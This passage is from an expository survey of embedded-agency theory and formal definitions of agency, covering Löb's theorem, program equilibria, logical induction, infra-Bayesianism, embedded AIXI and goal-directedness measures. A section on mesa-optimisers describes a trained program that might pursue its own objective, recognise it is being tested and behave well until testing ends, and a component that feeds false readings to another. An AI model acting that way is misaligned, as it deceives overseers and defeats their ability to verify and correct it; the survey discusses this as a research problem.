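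3. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can carry out this argument itself, which means that it proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and more thinking won't help. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof and consider several repairs. An agent that tries short proofs first will take the $10 in this simple world, but in a world slightly harder to predict, the spurious proof can be the shorter one. Adding uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can still make the same mistake when it reasons about the case where it does. Another agent might believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits.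 It will expect turning right to go badly because it would be malfunctioning, so it will always turn left, for no good reason.

Random exploration is more promising. An agent that occasionally tries each action, at moments it can't predict, gets real evidence about their results. But that evidence comes from unpredictable actions, and deliberate ones may have different results. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, interviewed by an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not foresee a random, one-off theft, and it might go unpunished, but an applicant with a settled policy of stealing wouldn't get the job.

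### Programs that read each other

Löb's theorem also underlies the best-developed positive result in this area. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey written to recruit mathematicians, explains the result using two programs that can read each other's source code before they play the prisoner's dilemma. CliqueBot cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate, but if one has an extra space in its code, both defect. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it.

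In 2014 Barász, Christiano and colleagues proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proves P, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. PA can prove this implication, □P → P, so by Löb's theorem it proves P. FairBot also can't be exploited. As long as PA proves only truths about these programs, it never proves that a defector cooperates, so FairBot never cooperates with one.

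FairBot is not an ideal agent, though, because it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, and gets 3 when it could have had 5. FairBot also doesn't settle the question of counterfactuals, because it never compares its options. Its designers did that from outside the game, where they could swap one program for another and see which did better. Demski and Garrabrant point out that swapping programs already divides the world into an agent and an environment with a place for the agent, and making that division is most of the problem.

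The original FairBot also searches through proofs of unlimited length. Andrew Critch analysed a version that stops at proofs of length k, and two copies of it cooperate once k is large enough. Levine lists the question of how large k must be as an open problem. Levine also reports that Duclaux and colleagues have used the proof language Lean 4 to check cooperation proofs of this kind by computer.

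Under another proposal, Wei Dai's updateless decision theory of 2009, an agent does whatever it would have committed itself to in advance. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice pays p² dollars. If she draws a low card and shows it, she pays nothing. But Bob understands how Alice thinks, so if she shows her low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high, and she will pay $1 whenever she draws a high card. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half every time and she pays 25 cents. Before the draw she would commit to never showing, and under updateless decision theory she keeps to that even when she draws a low card.

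This works only if Alice's earlier self could foresee every situation she might end up in. In a card game that is easy.

### When the truth is not on the list

An agent inside the world can't list every way the world might be. Bayesian learning assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, an assumption called realizability, and can go badly wrong when none of them is. Suppose a reasoner starts with even odds between two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time, and the coin is in fact fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When heads are ten ahead, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the reasoner is 98% sure that the coin favours heads. If the tossing goes on forever, heads and tails will each lead by ten again and again, and the reasoner will keep switching between being nearly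 certain of one hypothesis and nearly certain of the other.

A weaker guarantee holds even when none of the reasoner's hypotheses is true. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/8, the reasoner's total prediction score never falls more than log₂ 8 = 3 bits behind that hypothesis. So the reasoner predicts almost as well as its best hypothesis. This guarantees little about how well it acts, and Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability.

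Even an agent with the right hypothesis may be unable to work out what it implies. A robot could know the laws of physics and the position of every cyclist and still not have time to compute where the cyclists will be. Standard probability theory doesn't account for this, because it requires every logical truth to have probability 1. No computer can fully meet that requirement, because Gödel's work implies that no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough theory. If a reasoner simply updates on each theorem as it is proved, its beliefs can swing about like those of the reasoner with the coin.

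### Logical induction

The most successful answer to this problem is logical induction, from Garrabrant and colleagues. They treat each mathematical statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A reasoner sets a price for every share each day, and the price is its degree of belief. Meanwhile a slow process of deduction proves one theorem after another. As Levine states the criterion, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit by trading at these prices. (Polynomial-time means, roughly, that the trader's computations stay feasible as the days go by.)

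To see how this produces sensible beliefs, suppose the reasoner sets a price of 20 cents on each of a series of statements such as "the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is 7", all about digits nobody has computed yet. If the digits have no pattern that a fast program could find, about one statement in ten is true. A trader that sells one share of each receives 20 cents per share and pays out 10 cents on average. It can limit its risk by waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones, while its profit grows forever. No trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the inductor's prices must drift towards 10 cents, the sensible estimate for someone who hasn't computed the digit. Similarly, the price of a provable statement can't stay at 90 cents, because a trader could keep buying it and collecting the difference.

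These guarantees hold only eventually. If the prices are absurd for the first billion days and good after that, each trader makes only a finite profit from the absurd ones, so the criterion is still satisfied. The criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that a logical inductor's beliefs are good on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets it, but the algorithm is far too slow to use. Logical induction is best seen as a definition of good reasoning under limited computation, much as AIXI is a definition of good action under unlimited computation. Levine suggests applying it to program games, where an agent could put a price on "the opponent cooperates" while it is still looking for a proof.

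### Infra-Bayesianism

Logical induction deals with consequences that take too long to compute. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism addresses worlds that are too big to describe by letting a hypothesis leave some matters open. Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, where a Bayesian would use only one.

Suppose an agent meets a dog. Patting it is worth 5 if the dog is friendly and −10 if it isn't, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the probability that the dog is friendly is p, the expected value of patting it is 5p − 10(1 − p) = 15p − 10. A Bayesian agent has to settle on a value of p, and will pat the dog if p is above two thirds. An infra-Bayesian agent may know only that p lies between 0.2 and 0.9, so the expected value of patting could be anything from −7 to 3.5. The agent judges each action by its worst case, and since −7 is less than 0, it leaves the dog alone.

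The rule doesn't always recommend doing nothing. Suppose throwing the dog a biscuit from a safe distance was worth 1 if the dog was friendly and 0 if it wasn't. The worst-case expected value would be 0.2, so the agent would throw the biscuit. If the agent learned that p was at least 0.7, patting the dog would be worth at least 0.5, but the biscuit would be worth at least 0.7, so the agent would still throw it. The agent would pat the dog only if it knew that p was above about 0.714.

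This method suits an embedded agent because a small hypothesis can be true of a large world. The robot might assume only that the lift works on weekdays. An exact model of the campus would not fit in its memory, but this partial one does, and if it is correct, the robot will do at least as well as the worst case it calculated. The drawback is that the method makes agents cautious. An agent that knows nothing about dogs has to allow for p = 0, where patting loses 10, so it never pats one, however many friendly dogs there are. How well the method works therefore depends on how much the agent can safely rule out.

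### Trusting a successor

People often plan a car journey without planning each turn of the wheel, because they trust their future selves to handle the details. An agent that builds a more intelligent successor can't work out the successor's choices in advance, so it needs the same kind of trust, which Löb's theorem makes hard to justify.

Suppose the robot acts only when its proof system, T, proves that the action serves its goal. It wants to build a successor with a faster processor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. Before it does so, it must prove that whatever the successor does will serve the goal. It knows that the successor will perform an action b only if T proves "b serves the goal". So, for every b, it needs T to prove this:

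If T proves "b serves the goal", then b serves the goal.

This has the form □P → P. If T proves this, then by Löb's theorem it also proves that b serves the goal, for any b, even driving into the lake. So if T is consistent and can prove that driving into the lake does not serve the goal, it can't prove the general statement, and the robot can't approve its successor. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, also applies to the robot's own future, because an embedded agent's future self is also part of its environment.

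The robot can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, if T is strong enough to prove that the weaker system is reliable. But that successor must then use a still weaker system for its own successor. If the first robot's system allows only five such steps, the robots can approve no more successors after five generations, even though each generation is meant to be more capable than the last.

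Dropping the demand for proof creates a different problem, which Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, no matter which day, and it trusts its future selves without good reason. It can leave the button alone today because it expects tomorrow's self to press it. Tomorrow's self reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button.

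In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the obstacle and found ways around it in some well-behaved settings. They began to extend these methods to probabilistic reasoning but considered the underlying problem only partly solved. According to *Embedded Agency*, the results up to 2019 covered only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which look for a good enough action instead of the best one. The obstacle depends on agents that act on proofs, and Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that no one expects future AI systems to work like that. They study the obstacle because it shows that our concept of a trustworthy successor is incomplete.

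A successor also needs the right goal, and a stand-in for the goal tends to fail once somebody optimises it. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish several ways this happens. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get players who perform less well than their height suggested, because height and skill are only partly correlated. Hard optimisation can also push a measure to extremes where the correlation disappears. The correlation may not be causal, as with the umbrella, or other agents may manipulate the measure. Careful Bayesian estimates would correct the coach's mistake, but they are trustworthy only under realizability, which an embedded agent can't assume. Building corrigible successors, which would let people correct a badly chosen goal, is part of the same problem.

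### Parts with ends of their own

An agent is made of parts, and a part can become good at something that doesn't serve the agent's goal. Suppose one component of the robot forms beliefs about where the parcels are, and another plans routes and scores its plans by those beliefs. If the planner becomes powerful enough, the highest-scoring plan may be one that feeds the other component false readings.

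Such a conflict can arise without anyone intending it. Engineers often solve a problem by having a computer search through a huge number of programs and keep the one that does best in tests. The winning program may itself search for plans that score well on some objective. It is then called a mesa-optimiser, and the search that found it is called the base optimiser. The mesa-optimiser's objective can differ from the base optimiser's as long as the two agree on the tests. If every test building had an orange door, a program that seeks out orange doors would pass, but it would fail on the first campus with green ones. A more capable program might recognise that it was being tested and behave well until the tests were over.

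Demski and Garrabrant use a simple model to show how little testing can establish about safety. The model covers all programs of length n that print a string of digits. A program is safe if it prints 1 forever, and printing a single 0 is a catastrophe. We can watch the output but can't read the code. Some unsafe programs print 1 for a very long time before their first 0. Let B(n) be the largest number of ones that any unsafe program of length n prints before its first 0. To be certain that a program is safe, we would have to watch it print more than B(n) ones.

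B(n) is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. The best-known version gives the most steps a simple Turing machine can take before it halts, which is 107 for machines with four states and 47,176,870 for machines with five. Averaging doesn't help the tester, because even if only one program of length n had the longest delay and all the others were easy, the average would be about B(n)/2ⁿ, which still outgrows every computable function. Restricting the search to fast programs doesn't help either, since a program with slightly more code can wait much longer.

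This is a worst-case result about testing alone, and someone who could read the code would be in a better position. It also assumes nothing about how a program was found, whereas real training favours some programs over others. No theorem yet gives conditions under which a powerful search will not produce an optimiser that works against it. Demski and Garrabrant call this the big open problem in the area.

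### Putting AIXI inside the world

Several researchers have tried to turn AIXI into an embedded agent. The most direct way is to let it predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse such an agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. It treats the whole history of actions and observations as the output of one unknown program. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to the programs that would have produced that action, so it reasons evidentially.

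Researchers had long assumed that this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that in one sense it does. In their test environment, the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit as its reward, a rule that a person would see almost at once. Ordinary AIXI's belief in this rule never falls below some fixed level. But for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct rewards shrinks towards zero as the sequence goes on.

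The failure may never occur in practice. In the proof, an adversary chooses a sequence of actions that no computer program could generate. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would ever choose such a sequence. The universal distribution also leaves some probability unassigned, to allow for programs that stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter show that if we divide this probability among the possible next symbols, the agent eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, even when an adversary picks the actions. Whether anything similar holds for random environments is an open question.

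More fundamentally, joint AIXI can't be one of its own hypotheses, because it is harder to compute than any of them. For the same reason, two AIXI agents that meet can't include each other among their hypotheses. This violates the condition game theorists call a grain of truth, which requires each player to give some probability to what the other will actually do. Adding the second player to the first player's hypotheses isn't enough, because this changes how the first player behaves, and the second player's hypotheses are then out of date.

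Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoided this problem in 2015 by using reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle, such as "does this machine output 1 with probability greater than one half?" A machine could be programmed to ask this question about itself and then do the opposite of what the oracle says. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, saying yes half the time. The machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

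An AIXI with access to a reflective oracle can have hypotheses about worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter call this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. A computer can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit, so as far as anyone has shown, this agent is easier to approximate than the original AIXI. But it still needs unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would handle self-improvement.

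*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Hutter and others, mostly at Google, builds on this work. Its agents have beliefs about universes that include both the agent and its environment, and they update these beliefs on their own actions as well as on what they observe. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma gives 80% to universes in which the opponent is its exact copy and 20% to universes in which the opponent tosses a coin, and suppose its own move doesn't change these weights. If it cooperates, it expects the opponent to cooperate with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and if it defects, it expects the opponent to defect with the same probability. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.7 and defecting 1.4, so it cooperates. An agent that kept its beliefs about itself and its opponent separate, and thought the opponent equally likely to cooperate or defect,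 would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it would defect.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that this link between an agent and its opponent follows from Occam's razor. A universe with two copies of a program is shorter to describe than one with two unrelated programs of the same length, because the program needs to be written out only once. They prove that a simplicity weighting like AIXI's always creates some link of this kind, whichever reference machine we choose.

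The main results of Meulemans and colleagues assume a grain of truth. Under this assumption, an agent's predictions about itself and the others converge to the true probabilities. They then use reflective oracles, and a new construction of their own, to build agents that satisfy the assumption. When agents of this type play one another, they approach a subjective equilibrium, in which each does the best it can by its own beliefs and nothing it observes contradicts them. This doesn't guarantee cooperation. Beliefs about moves that nobody makes can stay wrong, so two agents that each expect cooperation to be met with defection could go on defecting and never find out that they are wrong. The agents also have to plan further and further ahead. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to learn the best response to its own beliefs if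 its reference machine is bad enough. The proof adapts Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors.

The theory's agents also reason evidentially, though this doesn't settle the dispute over decision theory. Evidential reasoning was chosen partly because it allows copies to cooperate and partly because it resembles how current AI models predict text. Meulemans and colleagues leave out functional decision theory, which relies on logical counterfactuals, because it is hard to formalise in their setting.

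These agents are part of the world in the sense that they can predict themselves and be predicted by others, but they aren't smaller than the world. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 and modeled the agent as just a set of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the environment. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring define an agent's intelligence by imagining a designer who stands outside the universe and chooses which agent to put in it, while an embedded agent can't step outside to make that choice.

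## What makes a system an agent?

AIXI, FairBot and the campus robots are agents because somebody defined them as agents, but an unfamiliar machine, a bacterium or a trained neural network comes with no such definition. The standard test case is a thermostat. With its dial set to 20°C, its switch turns the heater on when the temperature sensor reads below 20 and off otherwise. The thermostat fits the provisional definition of an agent because it receives observations, acts on them and keeps the room near 20, yet most people would hesitate to say that it wants anything.

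### Predicting by beliefs and goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question through prediction. We can predict a system's behaviour from its physics (the physical stance), from what its designer meant it to do (the design stance), or from what a rational agent with certain beliefs and goals would do in its place (the intentional stance). It is far easier to predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and looking for a good move than by tracing the currents in the processor. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by ascribing them to it, and having them consists in nothing more.

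Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. "It thinks the room is too cold and wants it warmer" gives the right predictions, but so does "it switches on below 20 degrees", which is no harder to use. So the thermostat only just counts. To be more exact, we need to know how much attributing goals to a system improves our predictions, and which alternative description we are comparing against.

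### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's contrast into a calculation. They compare two kinds of description. A device description gives the output for each input directly. An agent description gives a utility function and predicts that the system will usually choose the best action by that function, with occasional mistakes. An observer who has seen inputs x and outputs y, and who started with even odds, applies Bayes' rule:

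P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

Here M_g(y | x) is the average probability of the outputs under the agent descriptions, with each description weighted by its initial plausibility. M_d(y | x) is the same average for the device descriptions.

Suppose the observer weights descriptions as AIXI does, so that each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose also that the best description of each kind predicts every click of the thermostat. If the rule "on below 20" and the goal "keep the room near 20" each take 20 bits, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is one half. If the goal takes only 17 bits, it has eight times the weight, and the probability rises to 8/9, or about 89%. Orseau and colleagues do not do this calculation, but they likewise say that the thermostat is on a "knife edge" because its two descriptions are about equally simple.

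Other cases are clearer. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. The policy network in the Go program AlphaGo is the opposite case. It merely reacts to the board position, but a mechanical description of it is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

Orseau and colleagues tested the formula on a triangle that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. They described the triangle either as a device, which reacts only to the square in front and the last move, or as an agent, which heads for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions fitted its path hundreds of millions of times better than the agent descriptions. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent descriptions fitted more than 900 times better. The triangle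 still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a simple device would have had trouble getting there.

In another trial, a triangle that changed its target halfway was classified as an agent only if the observer's agent descriptions allowed for changes of goal. Otherwise the device descriptions fitted better. A triangle that moved at random had a 92% probability of being a device, even though neither kind of description fitted it well, because the formula only compares the two kinds with each other.

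### Would it act differently in a different world?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. They object that a method based only on what a system actually does may mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happens to block a pipe as well as a designed plug would. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider. They add that a system with a single yes-or-no choice has so little behaviour that attributing a goal to it cannot shorten its description.

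One example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can step left or right, but the ground is icy, so it goes the way it intended only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 90% and on the left with probability 10%. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it steps right and 0.3 if it steps left, so it learns to step right. If the experimenter reverses the odds, a mouse that has had time to notice will step left.

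The test separates what happens on one trial from the rule behind it. The mouse's step, its final position and whether it gets the cheese are ordinary variables. Their mechanisms are, in order, the mouse's habit of stepping right, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds for the cheese. The algorithm has four steps.

1. *Find the causal arrows.* Hold everything fixed except two items, change one of them and see whether the other responds. Repeat this for every pair. The mouse's habit responds to the odds for the cheese and to the slipperiness of the ice, so an arrow runs to the habit from each of them.
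2. *Separate ends from means.* For each arrow between mechanisms, cut the variable at its start off from its effects. If the mouse gets the cheese or not regardless of its position, it stops responding to the ice, so position was only a means. The cheese has no further effects in this example, so there is nothing to cut, and the habit still responds to the odds.
3. *Check that the response has a purpose.* Now cut the mouse's step off from its effects, so that it no longer influences where the mouse ends up. The habit stops responding to the odds for the cheese. If it still responded, the algorithm would discard the arrow, because the response would have nothing to do with the consequences of stepping.
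4. *Label the variables.* One arrow has survived, from the cheese to the step. The step is therefore a decision, and the cheese is what the decision is for. In a larger system, decisions and goals that surviving arrows link together belong to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that these steps correctly identify every decision and goal under five assumptions. One is that agents choose optimally after every change, which requires them to find out about it. Another is that the experimenter can replace any mechanism with any rule. Under weaker conditions, the algorithm still finds the real decisions but may also report false ones.

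The thermostat fails this test. Levine imagines wiring it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat switches on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder, and it never adapts. But if the designers had known about the air conditioner, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is one. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and a numerical reward strengthens those that work. The training process would produce a different policy in a different world, but the finished policy is usually no longer updated. A language model that can read in its prompt about a change in the world and alter its plan may be an exception, because it can adapt without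 being retrained.

### How much does a goal help to predict?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than chance does, whereas the causal test gives only a yes or no answer.

A goal alone doesn't predict anything until we say how competently the system pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence, and at each level they choose the most random policy that does that well, so as to assume as little as possible. For a single decision d after an observation s, these policies have the form

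π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of d given s)

When β is 0, the policy chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more and more reliably. If the system has n options, its goal-directedness is

MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where the average is over the decisions that the system actually makes. For a series of decisions, we add up the terms.

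Suppose a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and walks towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The best β is log 2, which gives a step towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 yields log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

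We can score a thermostat using MacDermott and colleagues' method, though they don't do so themselves. Suppose the room is too cold half the time, and the goal gives 1 when the switch moves the temperature towards 20 and −1 when it moves the temperature away. A working thermostat scores 0.69 per decision. A broken one that always leaves the heater on is right half the time, so it scores 0. A working thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater makes the wrong choice every time, but it also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its choices perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a policy that reliably defeats a goal can score as highly as one that achieves it, since neither result looks like an accident. They mention that the score could be given a minus sign in such cases.

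The score also depends on how hard the goal is. In one experiment, an agent crossed a windy grid beside a cliff to reach a target area. When the experimenters enlarged the area from one square to four, the best policy's score for that goal fell, because more policies now did well on it. But when they had the computer search for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal that valued only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the original goal did. The measure can therefore find a narrower goal than the designer intended.

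### Where does the agent end?

All these tests require us to first decide which part of the world to test. For example, if we count the heater as part of the thermostat, replacing the heater with an air conditioner changes the system rather than the world it acts on, so we need some other change for the causal test.

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which he introduced in 2020, make this choice explicit. A frame is a matrix. Each row is something the agent could do, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell is the resulting world. Here is a frame for a thermostat:

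| | Cold evening | Mild evening |
|---|---|---|
| **Always on** | cold, heater on | mild, heater on |
| **Always off** | cold, heater off | mild, heater off |
| **On only if cold** | cold, heater on | mild, heater off |
| **On only if mild** | cold, heater off | mild, heater on |

The agent controls a fact if one row makes it true in every column and another row makes it false in every column. The first two rows do this for "the heater is on", but no rows do it for "the evening is cold". The agent observes a fact if, for any two rows, some row matches the first when the fact is true and the second when it is false. This agent observes whether the evening is cold. If we delete the bottom two rows, it still controls the heater but no longer observes whether the evening is cold.

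Garrabrant proved that an agent can't both control and observe the same fact. Otherwise it could adopt the policy "turn the heater on if it is off, and off if it is on", which has no consistent result. The proof doesn't require the matrix to represent time or sensors.

But an actual thermostat has only the third row, and an agent with one row controls nothing. The other rows are thermostats that somebody might have built. Counting them means counting the designer's options, as Kenton and colleagues do when they include the creation process. A frame also doesn't determine which side is the agent, because swapping the rows and columns gives another valid frame, in which the weather is the agent and the thermostat is its environment.

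In his 2022 work on boundaries, Andrew Critch looks for the dividing line in the physical world. He divides a system and its surroundings into an interior, a passive boundary that takes in influences, an active boundary that passes influences out, and an environment. The boundary is perfect if, from one moment to the next, the environment affects the interior only through the passive part and the interior affects the environment only through the active part. Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leak by how much information crosses by any route other than these two.

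In the thermostat, the circuit is the interior, the sensor is the passive boundary and the switch is the active one. If a lamp heats the circuit directly and makes it misfire, the heat has affected the interior without passing through the sensor. A thermostat with a good casing has a clear boundary, but so does a stone. Critch was mainly interested in living things, which, unlike a thermostat, also act to keep their boundaries intact, as a cell does when it repairs its membrane.

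### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues start from a similar boundary, known as a Markov blanket, but describe the agent inside it differently. The accounts so far give an agent beliefs about what is true and a separate utility function for what is good. In Friston's theory, called active inference, a goal is also a kind of prediction. A creature that predicts a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat, which makes the prediction come true.

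Surprise here is a number: the surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability. In Levine's version, an agent has a goal distribution g, which gives high probability to the observations it would like, and it chooses the policy π with the lowest expected free energy:

F(π) = Σ expected surprise of the observations, measured by g − Σ information they are expected to bring about the hidden state of the world

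Each sum is over the time steps. Suppose g gives "comfortable" a probability of 0.9 and "cold" 0.1. Their surprises are 0.11 and 2.30. If the heater makes the room comfortable with probability 0.95, the expected surprise of turning it on is about 0.22. If the room is comfortable with probability 0.3 when the heater is off, the expected surprise of leaving it off is about 1.64. If both choices provide the same information, the agent turns the heater on.

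The attraction of this account is that it treats perception and action alike. After an observation x, the agent chooses a belief q about the hidden state that minimises

F(q, x) = KL(q ‖ exact belief) − log p(x)

where KL measures how far q is from the belief that Bayes' rule would give, and is zero only when they are equal. The last term is the surprise of the observation, which the choice of q doesn't affect. So an agent that can only represent simple beliefs ends up with the closest one to the exact answer. It can compute F without summing over every possible state of the world, which exact Bayesian updating requires and which is often unaffordable. In perception, the agent changes its belief to fit the world, and in action it changes the world to fit its goal.

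The term for information also gives the agent a direct reason to be curious. If the agent thought the window was equally likely to be open or closed, and could find out by looking, the look would be worth log 2, or about 0.69. AIXI, by contrast, looks only if it can work out that looking will lead to more reward later, which may take a lot of planning.

Critics have asked why an agent that avoids surprise doesn't just stay in a dark, quiet room. An agent that minimised surprise relative to its own predictions might do this. The usual answer is that the goal distribution makes a dark room without food surprising, and that a dark room provides no information. This answer seems adequate, but it makes active inference less of a rival to expected utility maximisation. If we define the utility of an observation as log g, minimising the first sum is the same as maximising expected utility. Active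 inference still differs in its bonus for information and its method of approximating beliefs. It also shares a problem with AIXI, because its goals concern observations. An agent whose goal was a temperature reading of 20 could achieve it by holding a match under its sensor.

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent under active inference depends on the standard used. We can describe it as minimising its surprise, but the same is true of many things that stay in a steady state. In 2018 Kirchhoff and colleagues called this "mere" active inference and gave coupled pendulums as an example. They called a system autonomous only if it models the future consequences of its actions. A thermostat doesn't meet this stricter standard, because it never looks ahead or gathers information before it acts.

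### Does a rock have goals?

An old objection to all such accounts is that any behaviour fits some utility function. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. A utility function that gives zero to every outcome fits all behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour have known of this problem since the 1990s.

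Dennett replied that we should attribute a goal to something only if we learn something by doing so. We learn nothing new by saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is. Orseau and colleagues make this reply exact with a formula that favors explaining a rock's behavior by a goal only if that explanation predicts better than physics or is simpler to state.

MEG rules out the zero utility function, because a goal that makes all actions equal predicts no better than chance. To rule out functions that reward a system for whatever it does, MacDermott and colleagues define the goal using only variables such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and leave out the system's own actions. A rock can still score highly. Suppose a rock on a slope could go up or down, and we assign it the goal of reaching the lowest possible height. It always goes down, so it scores 0.69, as much as the perfect mouse.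 This happens because MEG compares the goal only with random choice, and the rock's movement isn't random. To rule out the rock, we need to compare the goal with a mechanical description as well, or use the causal test, which the rock in the pipe fails even if it blocks the water well.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

In each of the replies so far, the observer chooses something, whether starting weights, variables or changes to the world. Abel and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition, under which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to them. They argue that each part of this definition depends on a frame, meaning a set of prior choices.

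- *The boundary*: the physicist Niels Bohr discussed a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the world depending on how the person uses it.
- *The source of action*: a wall falls when a wrecking ball hits it, and we blame the ball. But the causal test can find an agent with one choice of variables and none with another, as Kenton and colleagues say themselves.
- *Goals*: since a goal of some kind fits any behaviour, we need a further principle to say which goals are meaningful.
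- *Adaptation*: a rule that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts, and fixed if only a change of rule counts.

Abel and colleagues describe this as a philosophical argument, not a formal proof. It is persuasive within its limits, but a property can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. A train's speed depends on one too, and we can measure that speed once we have chosen the frame. Some of the disagreements also disappear when we specify which system and which property we mean. By the causal test, the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat plus its factory is. These are different systems, and both verdicts hold for every observer. Likewise, the two senses of "adaptive" are different properties, and a thermostat has only one of them.

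Goals are harder because there is no neutral way to decide which descriptions are simple, and Orseau and colleagues show how much this choice can matter. If all computable devices are allowed, they include a program that can imitate any agent, so the advantage of calling something an agent can never exceed the length of that program. If we instead penalise devices for slow computation but don't penalise agents for the computation they use to plan, almost everything starts to look like an agent. To offset this, Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's goals.

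Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, which leads back to Dennett. But how useful a description is depends on who is using it. Dennett argued that a being that could calculate the path of every atom would still miss a pattern, even though it would not need to describe anything in terms of goals. For example, a stockbroker can buy shares by telephone or by typing, in countless physically different ways, with the same effect on the market. Someone who knew only the atoms would not see what those ways had in common. This pattern exists whether or not anyone finds it convenient, so agency is more than a matter of an observer's taste, even if it has no sharp boundary.

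### Measuring language models

Language models are a hard case because they predict text. Applying MEG to the words a model produces would not be very informative, because every deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs if there are enough utility functions to choose from. Researchers instead place the model in a small world where its words count as actions.

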